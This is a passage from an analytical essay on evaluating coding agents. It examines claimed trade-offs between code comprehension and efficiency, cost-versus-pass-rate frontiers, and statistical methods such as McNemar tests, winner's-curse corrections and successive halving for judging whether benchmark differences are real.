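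The interval treats the models as a random sample, but the researchers chose six well-known models from three companies. It is still a useful warning, because running 8,000 tasks makes each model's average precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

### The claimed cost of modifying files

The researchers also claim that modifying more files lowers efficiency by 0.015 points per thousand files. They calculate that going from 10,000 files to 35,000 therefore lowers efficiency by 0.375 points. But the best and worst efficiency scores in the table differ by only 0.034, about a tenth of that. If Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.633 fell by 0.375, it would be 0.258, which is impossible because the rescaling sets a minimum of 0.40.

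In a straight line fitted to the six models, the efficiency score falls by about 0.0008 points per thousand files modified, or 0.02 for 25,000 files. Gemini again accounts for this drop, since among the other five models, those that modified more files had higher efficiency scores.

The researchers say that the relationship persists after they control for task complexity, and that this confirms that modifying files causes the loss. But they compared models that differ in many other ways, including how they write code, and didn't test the effect of limiting how many files an agent could modify. Part of the relationship is also built into the score, since information coverage divides by the number of files modified. If two models read the same relevant files, the one that modifies more of them gets a lower score.

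The same table undermines the researchers' claim that they removed "file count bias", the tendency of a metric to reward agents for modifying more files. As evidence, they cite a correlation of +0.23 between files modified and comprehension, but recalculating it from the table gives +0.71. Without Gemini, the correlation falls to −0.22, so the table can't show whether they eliminated the bias.

The paper also describes comprehension as rising until an agent reaches 15 to 20 turns, then falling. Gemini averaged the most turns, 19.35, and had the highest comprehension. No model averaged more than 20 turns, so the six averages do not show a decline.

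### What holds up

The models worked differently. On the same tasks with the same tools, Gemini took twice as many turns as GPT-4o and modified more than three times as many files. Across 8,000 tasks, these differences are too large to come from a few unusual sessions. Models that took more turns also had lower efficiency scores, even with Gemini left out. With five models, this pattern could still be chance, and it is hard to interpret because the score doesn't count the resources the turns used.

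The researchers describe two styles behind these numbers. Some agents explore by modifying files, trying a change and then revising it. Others read and plan first, then make a few targeted changes. This fits the contrast between Gemini and the rest, but the published tables don't include counts of how often each model searched, read or revised a file, so it is a plausible reading of the logs, not a measured result. GPT-5 doesn't fit neatly into either style, because it took the second-most turns but modified the fewest files.

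The benchmark's basic idea of reporting how an agent worked alongside how well it did is also sound. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which compares the steps agents take, calls a pass or fail result a coarse signal. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points out that a passing test doesn't show how much the agent changed or which code it inspected. It recommends establishing what is normal for each configuration before treating the size of a change as a sign of trouble. For example, going by the file counts here, four modified files would be typical for Gemini but unusual for GPT-5.

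With two separate scores, readers could also see that Sonnet 4.5 beat four of the models on both measures, and the published breakdown let them trace the gap between Sonnet and Gemini to particular metrics.

The benchmark's existing data may be enough to properly test whether comprehension and efficiency conflict. According to the researchers, it recorded token counts, session lengths, compilation errors and test failures for every session. Plotting working solutions against tokens would show whether the models that understood the code better used more tokens.

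## Do other studies find the same conflict?

LoCoBench-Agent compared six models in one scaffold and attributed the conflict between its scores to the way agents work. Other studies have recorded tokens, money or time alongside the quality of an agent's answers or fixes. Their results can look contradictory, largely because they compare different things. Some test whether an agent does better when it explores more, others whether better models use more resources, and a few whether a different way of searching the code improves both quality and efficiency. For example, an agent might do better by reading more code even if the best model also uses the fewest resources.

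### Does an agent gain by exploring more?

Models answer questions about a codebase much better when they read some of the code than when they read none. Peng and colleagues tested six models on the 720 SWE-QA questions in five ways. The models answered directly, answered using the ten best matches from a code search (either whole functions or 500-line stretches), or explored the project themselves in SWE-agent or OpenHands, with at most ten steps per question. The table shows the published results averaged over the six models. Its last column is the sum of the scores for correctness and completeness, which depend most on knowing the code.

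| Method | Tokens per question | Score (out of 100) | Correctness and completeness (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 157 | 54.9 | 14.1 |
| Search, whole functions | 3,172 | 61.7 | 18.6 |
| Search, 500-line stretches | 6,440 | 64.3 | 19.6 |
| OpenHands | 88,975 | 67.9 | 22.8 |
| SWE-agent | 130,653 | 65.3 | 22.1 |

Peng and colleagues say the agents used about 100 times as many tokens as direct answers, but their own averages give ratios of about 570 for OpenHands and 830 for SWE-agent.

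Most of the improvement came from the first few thousand tokens. Going from a direct answer to the 500-line search added 9.4 points for about 6,300 tokens, while going from there to OpenHands added 3.6 points for another 82,500. The second step may help more than those scores suggest, because three software engineers who graded GPT-5.1's answers put OpenHands 8.7 points ahead of the 500-line search, while the model judge put it 4.0 points ahead.

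Exploring didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the smallest of the six, scored 57.4 in SWE-agent and 64.9 with the 500-line search, even though it used 22 times as many tokens in SWE-agent.

SWE Atlas also links exploration with better results. Raghavendra and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent and in their developers' scaffolds, keeping each model's effort setting the same. The models made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in Codex CLI and Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4's pass rate over the whole benchmark rose from 38.0% to 43.5%, and Opus 4.6's rose from 31.8% to 34.9%. The scaffolds also differ in their instructions and tools, so the extra tool calls may not explain the higher scores.

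Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by also keeping the scaffold fixed. They tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified and ranked each model's four runs at each task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. (Their introduction says that accuracy falls at the highest cost, but their abstract and results describe a plateau.) The agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the expensive runs.

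This is good evidence that an expensive run is no more likely to succeed than a moderately priced one. It is weaker evidence that the extra spending does nothing, because failing can itself make a run expensive. An agent that misreads a bug early on, for example, keeps searching. If the researchers had stopped every run at the second-cheapest level, some of the longer runs that eventually succeeded would have failed.

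The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on tasks that used more tokens. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that on SWE-QA, answers to questions that took more tokens or tool calls scored the same or lower. Hard questions need more work and also get worse answers, so neither pattern shows what would happen if an agent put more work into the same question.

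Finding that out requires changing how much the agent explores. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with web searches. Its 500 tasks come from 246 GitHub projects, and many need information from outside the codebase. They include fixing bugs that involve other projects or specialist science, updating code after a library changes, and building a project from a written description.

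GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI with its default prompt and again with a prompt that encouraged it to search the web as it worked. With the second prompt, it made 2.8 times as many searches and used its local coding tools about as much as before. Its average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7. Most of the gain came on tasks where outside knowledge matters. Scores rose by 19.4 points on specialist science tasks and 8.9 on tasks involving other projects, but only 0.1 on building a project from a description.

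They also gave eight models in OpenHands two new tools, one for searching the web and one for reading pages. Seven of the eight improved, but by only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Models that searched more did not consistently gain more. In one failed task, the agent searched for advice on a newer version of the web framework Django than the project supported, then applied a method that didn't work with the project's older tests.

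These results suggest that exploration helps when an agent lacks a particular fact and can find it. Once the agent has the relevant code, or if it can't recognise that code, more searching mostly reduces efficiency.

### Do better models spend more?

The evidence is mixed. Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports a positive correlation between token use and accuracy on six of its nine benchmarks. This is a weak pattern, because if each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of nine would be positive about a quarter of the time. Only two of the benchmarks clearly involve work in an existing codebase.

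On SWE Atlas, the leading models in spring 2026 explored more than the others. Raghavendra and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 ran hundreds of commands and made more than twice as many file operations, searches and code runs as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 looked through the project at the start, whereas Opus 4.6 ran most of its code near the end. Using mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 answered 36.3% of the codebase questions correctly and Opus 4.6 answered 30.0%.

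GPT-5.4 ran at the "xhigh" effort setting and Opus 4.6 at "high", so some of the difference in activity may come from the settings. The leading models also wrote answers of more than 1,200 words. An answer must meet every item in a checklist, so a longer one has more chances to include them all. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4's best result now ranks tenth.

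More activity did not mean a higher bill. Raghavendra and colleagues also calculated the cost of the codebase questions and test-writing tasks together, using 642 attempts per model. Three models were on the frontier:

| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about $0.35 | about 15% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about $1.15 | about 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | about $1.90 | about 40% |

They note that cost per task increases with the pass rate, which is always true along a frontier. When models off the frontier are included, higher cost often didn't come with a higher pass rate. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cost more than GPT-5.4 and passed fewer tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex dominated Claude Sonnet 4.6.

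In SWE-QA, the better models spent less. With OpenHands, the two highest scorers used the fewest tokens:

| Model in OpenHands | Tokens per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71,319 | 70.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 44,591 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 110,831 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 103,381 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 118,245 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75,484 | 65.6 |

The correlation between tokens and score is −0.59, so the models that used fewer tokens tended to answer better, which is the opposite of a conflict. But there are only six models here, as in LoCoBench-Agent. The same uncertainty calculation gives a range from about −0.95 to +0.43, so the result is also consistent with a moderate tendency for better models to use more tokens.

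Bai and colleagues found that models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, but they also found exceptions in both directions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined strong accuracy with low token use, while Kimi K2 used the most tokens and was the least accurate of the eight models.

Chen and colleagues plotted score against tokens for the configurations in *BeyondSWE*. The smoothed curve rises at first, then flattens or declines. They conclude that agents often waste extra tokens on repeated exploration and failed repairs. The curve has at most 18 points, and each is a different combination of model, scaffold and prompt, so it doesn't show that any one agent would stop improving where the curve flattens. It does show that a large token budget doesn't guarantee a high score. Their claim that some low-token configurations remain competitive is less convincing. Their example, Seed-Coder-2.0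 with web search, scored 39.8, which was seventh of the eight models with that set-up. The best scored 48.7.

### When "efficiency" rewards rereading

The four models on *ContextBench* seem to be the clearest evidence against a conflict, because those that found relevant code more accurately also had higher "efficiency" scores. But efficiency here means how early an agent finds the relevant code. The leaderboard also lists cost in dollars, which gives the opposite impression. F1 in this table is for lines of code.

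| Model | F1 | "Efficiency" | Issues fixed | Reading steps | Lines per step | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.344 | 0.658 | 53.0% | 14.4 | 29.7 | $0.76 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.332 | 0.616 | 40.2% | 22.2 | 12.0 | $0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.312 | 0.591 | 47.2% | 5.9 | 119.3 | $0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.311 | 0.529 | 36.4% | 7.6 | 26.3 | $0.38 |

When F1 is measured on lines of code, the models rank in the same order on F1 and efficiency, but the two with the best F1 also cost the most. When it is measured on whole files, the rankings no longer match. GPT-5 has the best F1 and Devstral 2 falls to third.

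The two scores also have something in common. After each reading step, the researchers calculate recall for everything the agent has seen so far. The efficiency score is the average over all the steps:

efficiency = (recall after step 1 + recall after step 2 + … + recall after step *T*) / *T*

where *T* is the number of steps. Finding more of the relevant code therefore raises both scores. Rereading can raise the efficiency score as well. Suppose an agent finds half the relevant code in its first step and the rest in its second. If it stops there, it scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If it then spends two more steps rereading the same files, it scores (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875, even though it used more tokens and learned nothing new. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest efficiency score and also did the most rereading. On average, 71% of what it opened at each step was code it had already seen, compared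 with 49% for GPT-5.

The results for cost and issues fixed are similar to those of the other benchmarks. Gemini, GPT-5 and Sonnet are on the frontier, and in that order each fixed more issues and cost more than the one before. Devstral is off the frontier because it cost the most and fixed fewer issues than GPT-5 or Sonnet.

The researchers conclude that a balance between many small reads and a few large ones gives better results at lower cost. Their example of balance is Sonnet, which fixed the most issues but cost 69% more than GPT-5. GPT-5 read more code than Sonnet, about 700 lines per issue compared with 430, but in six steps instead of 14. GPT-5 was probably cheaper partly because it resent the conversation fewer times, though the models' prices also differ.

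### Can a better search design improve both?

If comprehension and efficiency were in direct conflict, any change to an agent that improved one would harm the other. The most direct test is by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, who gave four models the same 720 SWE-QA questions with each of two search designs.

In the first design, semantic search, the agent searches an index the researchers prepared in advance. They split each project into overlapping pieces of about 500 tokens, and each search returns the ten pieces closest in meaning to the agent's query. The agent can search again, open whole files and look up how the project is organised, but it has no other tools.

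The second design has no index. A planning agent hands the exploration to a subagent, which lists folders, searches for exact text, reads files and returns only a condensed result. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI use versions of this design. In the study, the planner and the subagent always used the same model.

Semantic search answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for delegated search. It passed more questions and cost less with every model:

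| Model | Search design | Passed | Input tokens per question | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | semantic | 48.4% | 303,000 | $0.103 | $0.21 | 329 s |
| | delegated | 42.8% | 524,000 | $0.187 | $0.44 | 106 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | semantic | 54.2% | 404,000 | $0.568 | $1.05 | 400 s |
| | delegated | 44.2% | 466,000 | $0.675 | $1.53 | 152 s |
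| Gemini 3 Flash | semantic | 89.3% | 254,000 | $0.160 | $0.18 | 101 s |
| | delegated | 39.7% | 577,000 | $0.341 | $0.86 | 262 s |
| Qwen3-235B | semantic | 68.8% | 34,000 | $0.009 | $0.01 | 42 s |
| | delegated | 58.2% | 761,000 | $0.169 | $0.29 | 105 s |

Semantic search dominates delegated search on both pass rate and cost in all four comparisons. Only two of the eight configurations are on the frontier, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, both with semantic search. With semantic search, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 3.5 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and passed far fewer questions, which is more evidence that better models don't have to cost more.

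The evidence that semantic search helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the 19-point gap, and the other three models gained only 5.6 to 10.6 points.

The result changes for the two Gemini 2.5 models if time counts as a third measure. Semantic search took about three times as long as delegated search with those models, so neither design dominates. Semantic search still dominates for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. A developer using Gemini 2.5 Flash might reasonably give up 5.6 points to get an answer in under two minutes instead of more than five. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues draw no conclusion from the times, because some runs took far longer than others and the test environment affected the times.

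### Why delegated search did worse

The researchers sorted all 1,621 failed answers by cause. With semantic search, 54% of the failures came from never finding the right code, often after many attempts. With delegated search, the largest group, 42%, came from the hand-off between the planner and the subagent, where either the subagent returned nothing usable or the planner failed to use what it returned. In 91% of the hand-off failures, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, so a user would have had no obvious sign of the failure.

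In the delegated design, subagents made 69% of the tool calls, so the planner did not see most of the work. Runs that got stuck in loops or stalled caused 14% of its failures, compared with 3% for semantic search. Each question had a limit of 15 minutes and 80 steps, and a run that reached either limit counted as a failure. Higher limits might have let some of those runs succeed, but would also have made them more expensive.

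SWE Atlas gives some indirect evidence that agents can do without subagents. Raghavendra and colleagues describe its codebase questions as well suited to delegation, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code used at least one subagent in nearly every attempt. GPT-5.4, tested in a version of Codex CLI without subagents, passed 40.8% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6 and 31.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the models differ, this comparison can't show whether the Claude models would have done better without subagents.

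SWE-QA provides a second example of a design change that improved both measures. OpenHands used fewer tokens than SWE-agent with all six models and scored higher with five. Kimi K2 scored higher in SWE-agent. Both scaffolds let the model explore the code, so a better score did not require more exploration.

### How far the search result applies

Of the two designs in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, one has an index but no subagent, and the other has a subagent but no index. The researchers treat them as complete packages because developers choose between complete tools, so the study shows which package worked better, but not whether the index helped, the subagent hurt, or both. Testing a single agent that searches for exact text, with neither an index nor a subagent, would have helped separate the two explanations.

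The result may also depend on the task. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite another study, SWE-Explore, in which agents that explored the code were better than conventional search at finding the lines relevant to a fix. Finding a line to change may require different tools from explaining how a feature works. Their own test covered only questions about Python projects and used one implementation of each design.

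Across the 15 projects, the advantage of semantic search over delegated search tended to shrink as the amount of code grew. It was still 13.7 points on the 100-point score for the largest project, SymPy, which has about 861,000 lines of Python. Delegated search scored higher on only one project, the mid-sized Django, by 3.0 points. A much larger codebase might reverse the result, but the study has no evidence of how large it would have to be.

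Preparing the index for all 15 projects cost less than $1, or about $0.0006 per question even if the whole cost is assigned to one model's run. Keeping an index up to date is harder. The benchmark uses fixed copies of each project, but a team that changes its code many times a day has to update the index each time. An agent that searches an outdated index, instead of reading the current files directly, can give a wrong answer without any warning.

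Each question also started a new conversation. Delegation is meant to keep the main conversation short over a long session with many tasks, so the study couldn't measure that benefit. A developer who works with the same agent all afternoon might save enough on later calls to make up for the subagent's extra cost.

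## When is a difference on the frontier real?

A frontier built from measured scores is an estimate, because each pass rate comes from a limited set of tasks that most agents attempted only once. Different tasks or a second run would move the points, and some configurations would join or leave the frontier.

Suppose five configurations have exactly the same true pass rate but different prices. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier, because the others offer nothing for the extra money. In a benchmark, though, a more expensive one joins the frontier whenever it happens to outscore all the cheaper ones. The second-cheapest has a one in two chance of this, the third-cheapest one in three, and so on. Ignoring ties, the average number of configurations on the measured frontier is

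1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.3

The chart would usually suggest that paying more buys a higher pass rate, when it buys nothing.

### The best score is usually too high

The top score on a benchmark is usually partly luck, so it tends to overstate the winner's ability, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, using 173 leaderboard entries and 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on that draw, and measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and rescaled it to a 500-task benchmark.

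The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that can't be reliably ranked using the benchmark. To check the correction for inflated top scores, they picked winners using half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.7. The estimated inflation was largest, at 3.9 points, on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

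A frontier repeats this selection at every price. Every configuration except the cheapest is on it because it outscored everything that cost less, so its measured pass rate is probably a little too high. The cheapest is on it because of its price, so its measured cost may be too low for the same reason.

### Comparing two runs on the same tasks

Srinivasan and Menzies tested which steps along HAL's frontiers are too large to attribute to chance. They extracted 58,197 records from HAL's public logs, each giving the outcome and cost of one attempt at one task. They dropped four benchmarks with incomplete records and, on the other seven, kept only the tasks that all the remaining runs shared. This left 262 runs. They then drew a frontier for each benchmark, without taking the convex hull, using the costs they had recalculated in their audit of HAL's published costs.

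Because all the runs on a benchmark faced the same tasks, the researchers could compare them task by task. The exact McNemar test does this for two runs, A and B:

1. Sort the tasks into four groups: both passed, both failed, only A passed, and only B passed.
2. Set aside the first two groups, which don't help to separate the runs. Call the number of remaining tasks *m*, and the size of the smaller remaining group *s*.
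3. Assume that the runs are equally good. Each disagreement is then like a coin toss, equally likely to favour A or B.
4. Calculate the chance that *m* tosses would be at least as lopsided as the actual split. This is the p-value:

*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *s*)] / 2^*m*

Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from *m*. If the split is even, the formula can exceed 1, in which case *p* counts as 1. If *p* is below 0.05, the difference is resolved. Otherwise it is an *unresolved difference*, meaning the benchmark has too few tasks to separate it from chance.

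For a given number of disagreements *m*, *p* is lowest when they all favour the same run. Then *s* is 0 and *p* = 2/2^*m*. Five such disagreements give 2/32, or 0.063, which is too high to be significant, while six give 2/64, or 0.031. The smallest gap that can be significant on a benchmark with *n* tasks is therefore 6/*n*. That is 12.5 percentage points for the 48 SWE-bench tasks in the study, and 1.2 points for the full 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

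Testing many pairs also produces more false differences. The 34 SWE-bench runs make 561 pairs, and a cut-off of 0.05 could let through up to 28 false differences even if all the runs were equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the cut-off so that only about 5% of the accepted differences should be false. On SWE-bench the corrected cut-off is about 0.030, so a pair now needs seven disagreements that all favour the same run, rather than six.

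### Five times the price for seven more tasks

The highest-scoring SWE-bench run cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. Another run cost $34.16, a fifth as much, and passed seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points. This is above the 12.5-point minimum, but whether the test resolves it depends on how the seven tasks arise:

| Only the leader passed | Only the cheaper run passed | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
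| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

Only the first split meets the corrected cut-off. The study found the difference unresolved, so the cheaper run must have passed at least one task that the leader failed. The differences between the leader and three other cheaper runs were also unresolved.

Across the seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one frontier run to the next more expensive one were unresolved.

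| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Unresolved pairs | Unresolved steps | Smallest resolvable gap (points) | Gap found 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | 40.1% | 3 of 4 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 61 | 45 | 67.5% | 7 of 8 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | 100% | 2 of 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| USACO | 15 | 307 | 21.9% | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
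| GAIA | 35 | 165 | 32.4% | 7 of 9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | 79.8% | 6 of 6 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| AssistantBench | 32 | 33 | 100% | 2 of 2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

The last column is more realistic. The smallest resolvable gap ignores the correction and assumes that every disagreement goes the same way, but in practice each agent passes some tasks that the other fails. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated benchmarks with the disagreement patterns they had observed. On SWE-bench, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, even without the correction.

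Every step was resolved on USACO, a set of 307 programming-contest problems. More tasks help, but they aren't always enough. On GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistants, seven of the nine steps were unresolved, probably because many runs on its frontier have similar scores.

The Claude Code results on CORE-Bench Hard described earlier now look less certain. Sonnet 4.5 passed seven more tasks than Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 passed seven more than Sonnet 4.5. The study's corrected significance cut-off for that benchmark is about 0.016, so either seven-task gap would be significant only if the cheaper model passed no task that the more expensive one failed. The 14-task gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 is much more likely to be real.

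The choice of correction matters less than the number of tasks. Without correction, 36.9% of the SWE-bench pairs were unresolved, compared with 62.6% under the stricter Bonferroni method. The test also treats tasks as independent, although several issues may come from the same project and share its difficulties, in which case the benchmark provides less evidence than its task count suggests.

### Unresolved does not mean equal

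Showing that two runs are about equally good takes a different test. Srinivasan and Menzies redrew the tasks at random many times to calculate a 90% interval for the difference between each pair of runs, then counted the pairs whose whole interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only about 27 of the 561 SWE-bench pairs (4.8%) did, whereas 225 were unresolved. For most of the unresolved pairs, a difference of more than 10 points remains possible.

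A buyer who treats an unresolved difference as no difference could therefore give up a large improvement. The leader's seven extra tasks are some evidence in its favour, and the best guess is that it is better by somewhat less than 14.6 points, because picking the highest-scoring run inflates its lead. The benchmark can't show whether that improvement is worth five times the price, so the $34.16 run deserves more testing before a team pays for the leader.

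The SciCode results were different. No pair was resolved, but 75.7% lay within 10 points, because every agent scored low and the range was only about nine points. Choosing the cheaper run there risks little loss in pass rate.

### Running the same configuration again

The McNemar test compares two runs. Most configurations on HAL have only one run, so a difference the test detects could still come partly from one configuration's run going unusually well.

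Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary from run to run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two scaffolds, ten times at each of two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, didn't remove the variation.

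Small differences early in an attempt can grow. In one Django task, two zero-temperature attempts by the same model had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the issue. Either attempt alone would give the wrong idea of how reliably the model understands that code.

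The number of runs that each configuration needs is roughly

runs ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference to detect)²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level takes nine runs of each configuration, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Smaller benchmarks need more runs. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 4.8 points on 48, and detecting even a 5-point gain takes about 15 runs of each configuration.

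A single comparison can miss a real difference in average performance. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times. The larger model, GLM-5.3, clearly beat the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash on average, at about 15 times the cost, but the smaller model did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs. Different agents running the same model were even harder to tell apart. The weaker agent had the better three-run average in 28% to 44% of comparisons. These results come from one machine-learning task, so the percentages may not apply to work on large codebases.

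Cost varies between identical runs too. The agent Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 in three attempts at the same job. Over 25 pairings, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on general-assistant and customer-service benchmarks. They also found high variation in resources such as cost and time, measured by dividing each resource's standard deviation by its mean.

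Totals over a whole benchmark are steadier because expensive and cheap attempts partly cancel out. If each task's cost has a standard deviation of half its mean, the total for 45 equally expensive tasks has a standard deviation of about 7%, which is still more than the 4% difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. The total varies more if a few tasks account for most of the cost.

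### Finding a good configuration for less

Extra tasks and repeated runs are expensive. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of one HAL run on its 50 SWE-bench tasks at $163. The paper suggests testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. In its hardest check, where the new agents used scaffolds that weren't used to choose the tasks, the smaller set put about 90% of agent pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. But the full benchmark's order is partly due to chance, so reproducing it doesn't show which agent is better. Dropping the hardest tasks also makes agents look cheaper than they are.

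A team that only needs one good configuration can save money by testing the weak ones less. *Successive halving* works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally between rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's money equally between the remaining candidates and test them.
3. Drop the half with the worst results.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

With 32 candidates and $320, the team runs five rounds of $64. Each candidate gets $2 in the first round, the surviving 16 get $4 each in the second, and the last two get $32 each in the fifth. Each finalist gets $62 of testing in total, compared with $10 if the team had split the money evenly.

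Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, adapted the method from earlier work to choose settings for machine-learning models by comparing them partway through training. They proved it finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. The required budget grows as the candidates' final results get closer together, so the method is good at discarding weak candidates but poor at choosing between nearly equal ones.

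Srinivasan and Menzies replayed successive halving on HAL's records, charging each stored result at its recorded cost. They set three limits on what a full run of the chosen agent could cost. A choice succeeded if it met the limit and its pass rate could not be distinguished from that of the best run within the limit. On SWE-bench, testing all 34 runs on all 48 tasks cost $5,400. Successive halving reached an average success rate of 80% after spending $354, or 6.6% of that. Testing every run on the same randomly chosen tasks took $756 to reach the same rate. Successive halving was the cheapest of the five methods on six benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh.

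The success criterion is lenient. It counts both the $34.16 run and the leader as successes, and on SciCode it counts any affordable run, because no difference there is resolved. With a quarter of the full SWE-bench budget, the method picked the highest-scoring affordable run only 60.5% of the time, although its picks averaged 1.4 points below the best.

The headline saving also assumes that the tester knows the cost of each attempt in advance. When costs were unknown and any failure to recommend an agent counted as a miss, successive halving was cheapest on four benchmarks instead of six. On a tight budget, the method can also drop an expensive configuration without testing it on any task. Because the replay used stored results, it doesn't show how the method would handle an agent that passes a task on one run and fails it on another.

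### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark that reports pass rate and cost should give an interval for each and state which sources of variation the interval includes. An interval that reflects only the choice of tasks will be too narrow to predict the next run's results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing a standard error with every score and, when comparing models, the paired difference with its own standard error.

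Separate intervals for two configurations can't replace the paired difference between them. The intervals may overlap even when one configuration passed nearly every task the other did, plus several more. *PACE* (2026), a study of systems that combine several models, draws an uncertainty band around a whole frontier and notes that checking for overlap is more cautious than testing the paired gap, because the bands don't account for both systems answering the same questions. The simplest remedy is to publish the outcome and token counts for every attempt, as HAL does, so that anyone can count how often two neighbours on the frontier had different outcomes.

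The same records can show how secure each configuration's place on the frontier is. Evaluators can redraw the tasks at random, using the same draw for every configuration, build a new frontier, and repeat this thousands of times. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) did this 10,000 times for methods that shorten a model's written reasoning. On one benchmark, two members of the original frontier kept their places in 91.2% and 99.8% of the redrawn frontiers, while close competitors sometimes joined them. A chart of coding agents could print such a percentage beside each point. When testing is incomplete, *Which Model for Which Role?* more cautiously places each configuration at the low end of its estimated quality and the high end of its estimated cost. This makes a configuration less likely to be recommended because of lucky early results, but it doesn't guarantee that every recommended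 configuration is close to the true frontier.

Not every configuration needs repeated runs. Five configurations are on the SWE-bench frontier in Srinivasan and Menzies's study, and none cost more than $170.78 to run. Running all five four more times would cost at most about $3,400 at the same prices, less than the $5,400 for running all 34 configurations once. The difference could pay for repeating configurations just below the frontier, since some may have missed it by chance.

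## When is a single combined score justified?

A frontier can leave a buyer with several configurations to choose from, and most teams want one default. A combined score settles the choice by turning pass rate, cost and anything else into a single number. This requires an exchange rate, such as how many dollars one more solved task is worth. The rate is explicit in some scores, but in others it is only implied by the formula, and nobody may have chosen it deliberately.

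### Equal weights

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is a simple average of three benchmarks: FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 software engineering tasks; Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 command-line tasks; and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 questions about codebases. Each agent gets three attempts at every task. The index does not include cost, tokens or running time.

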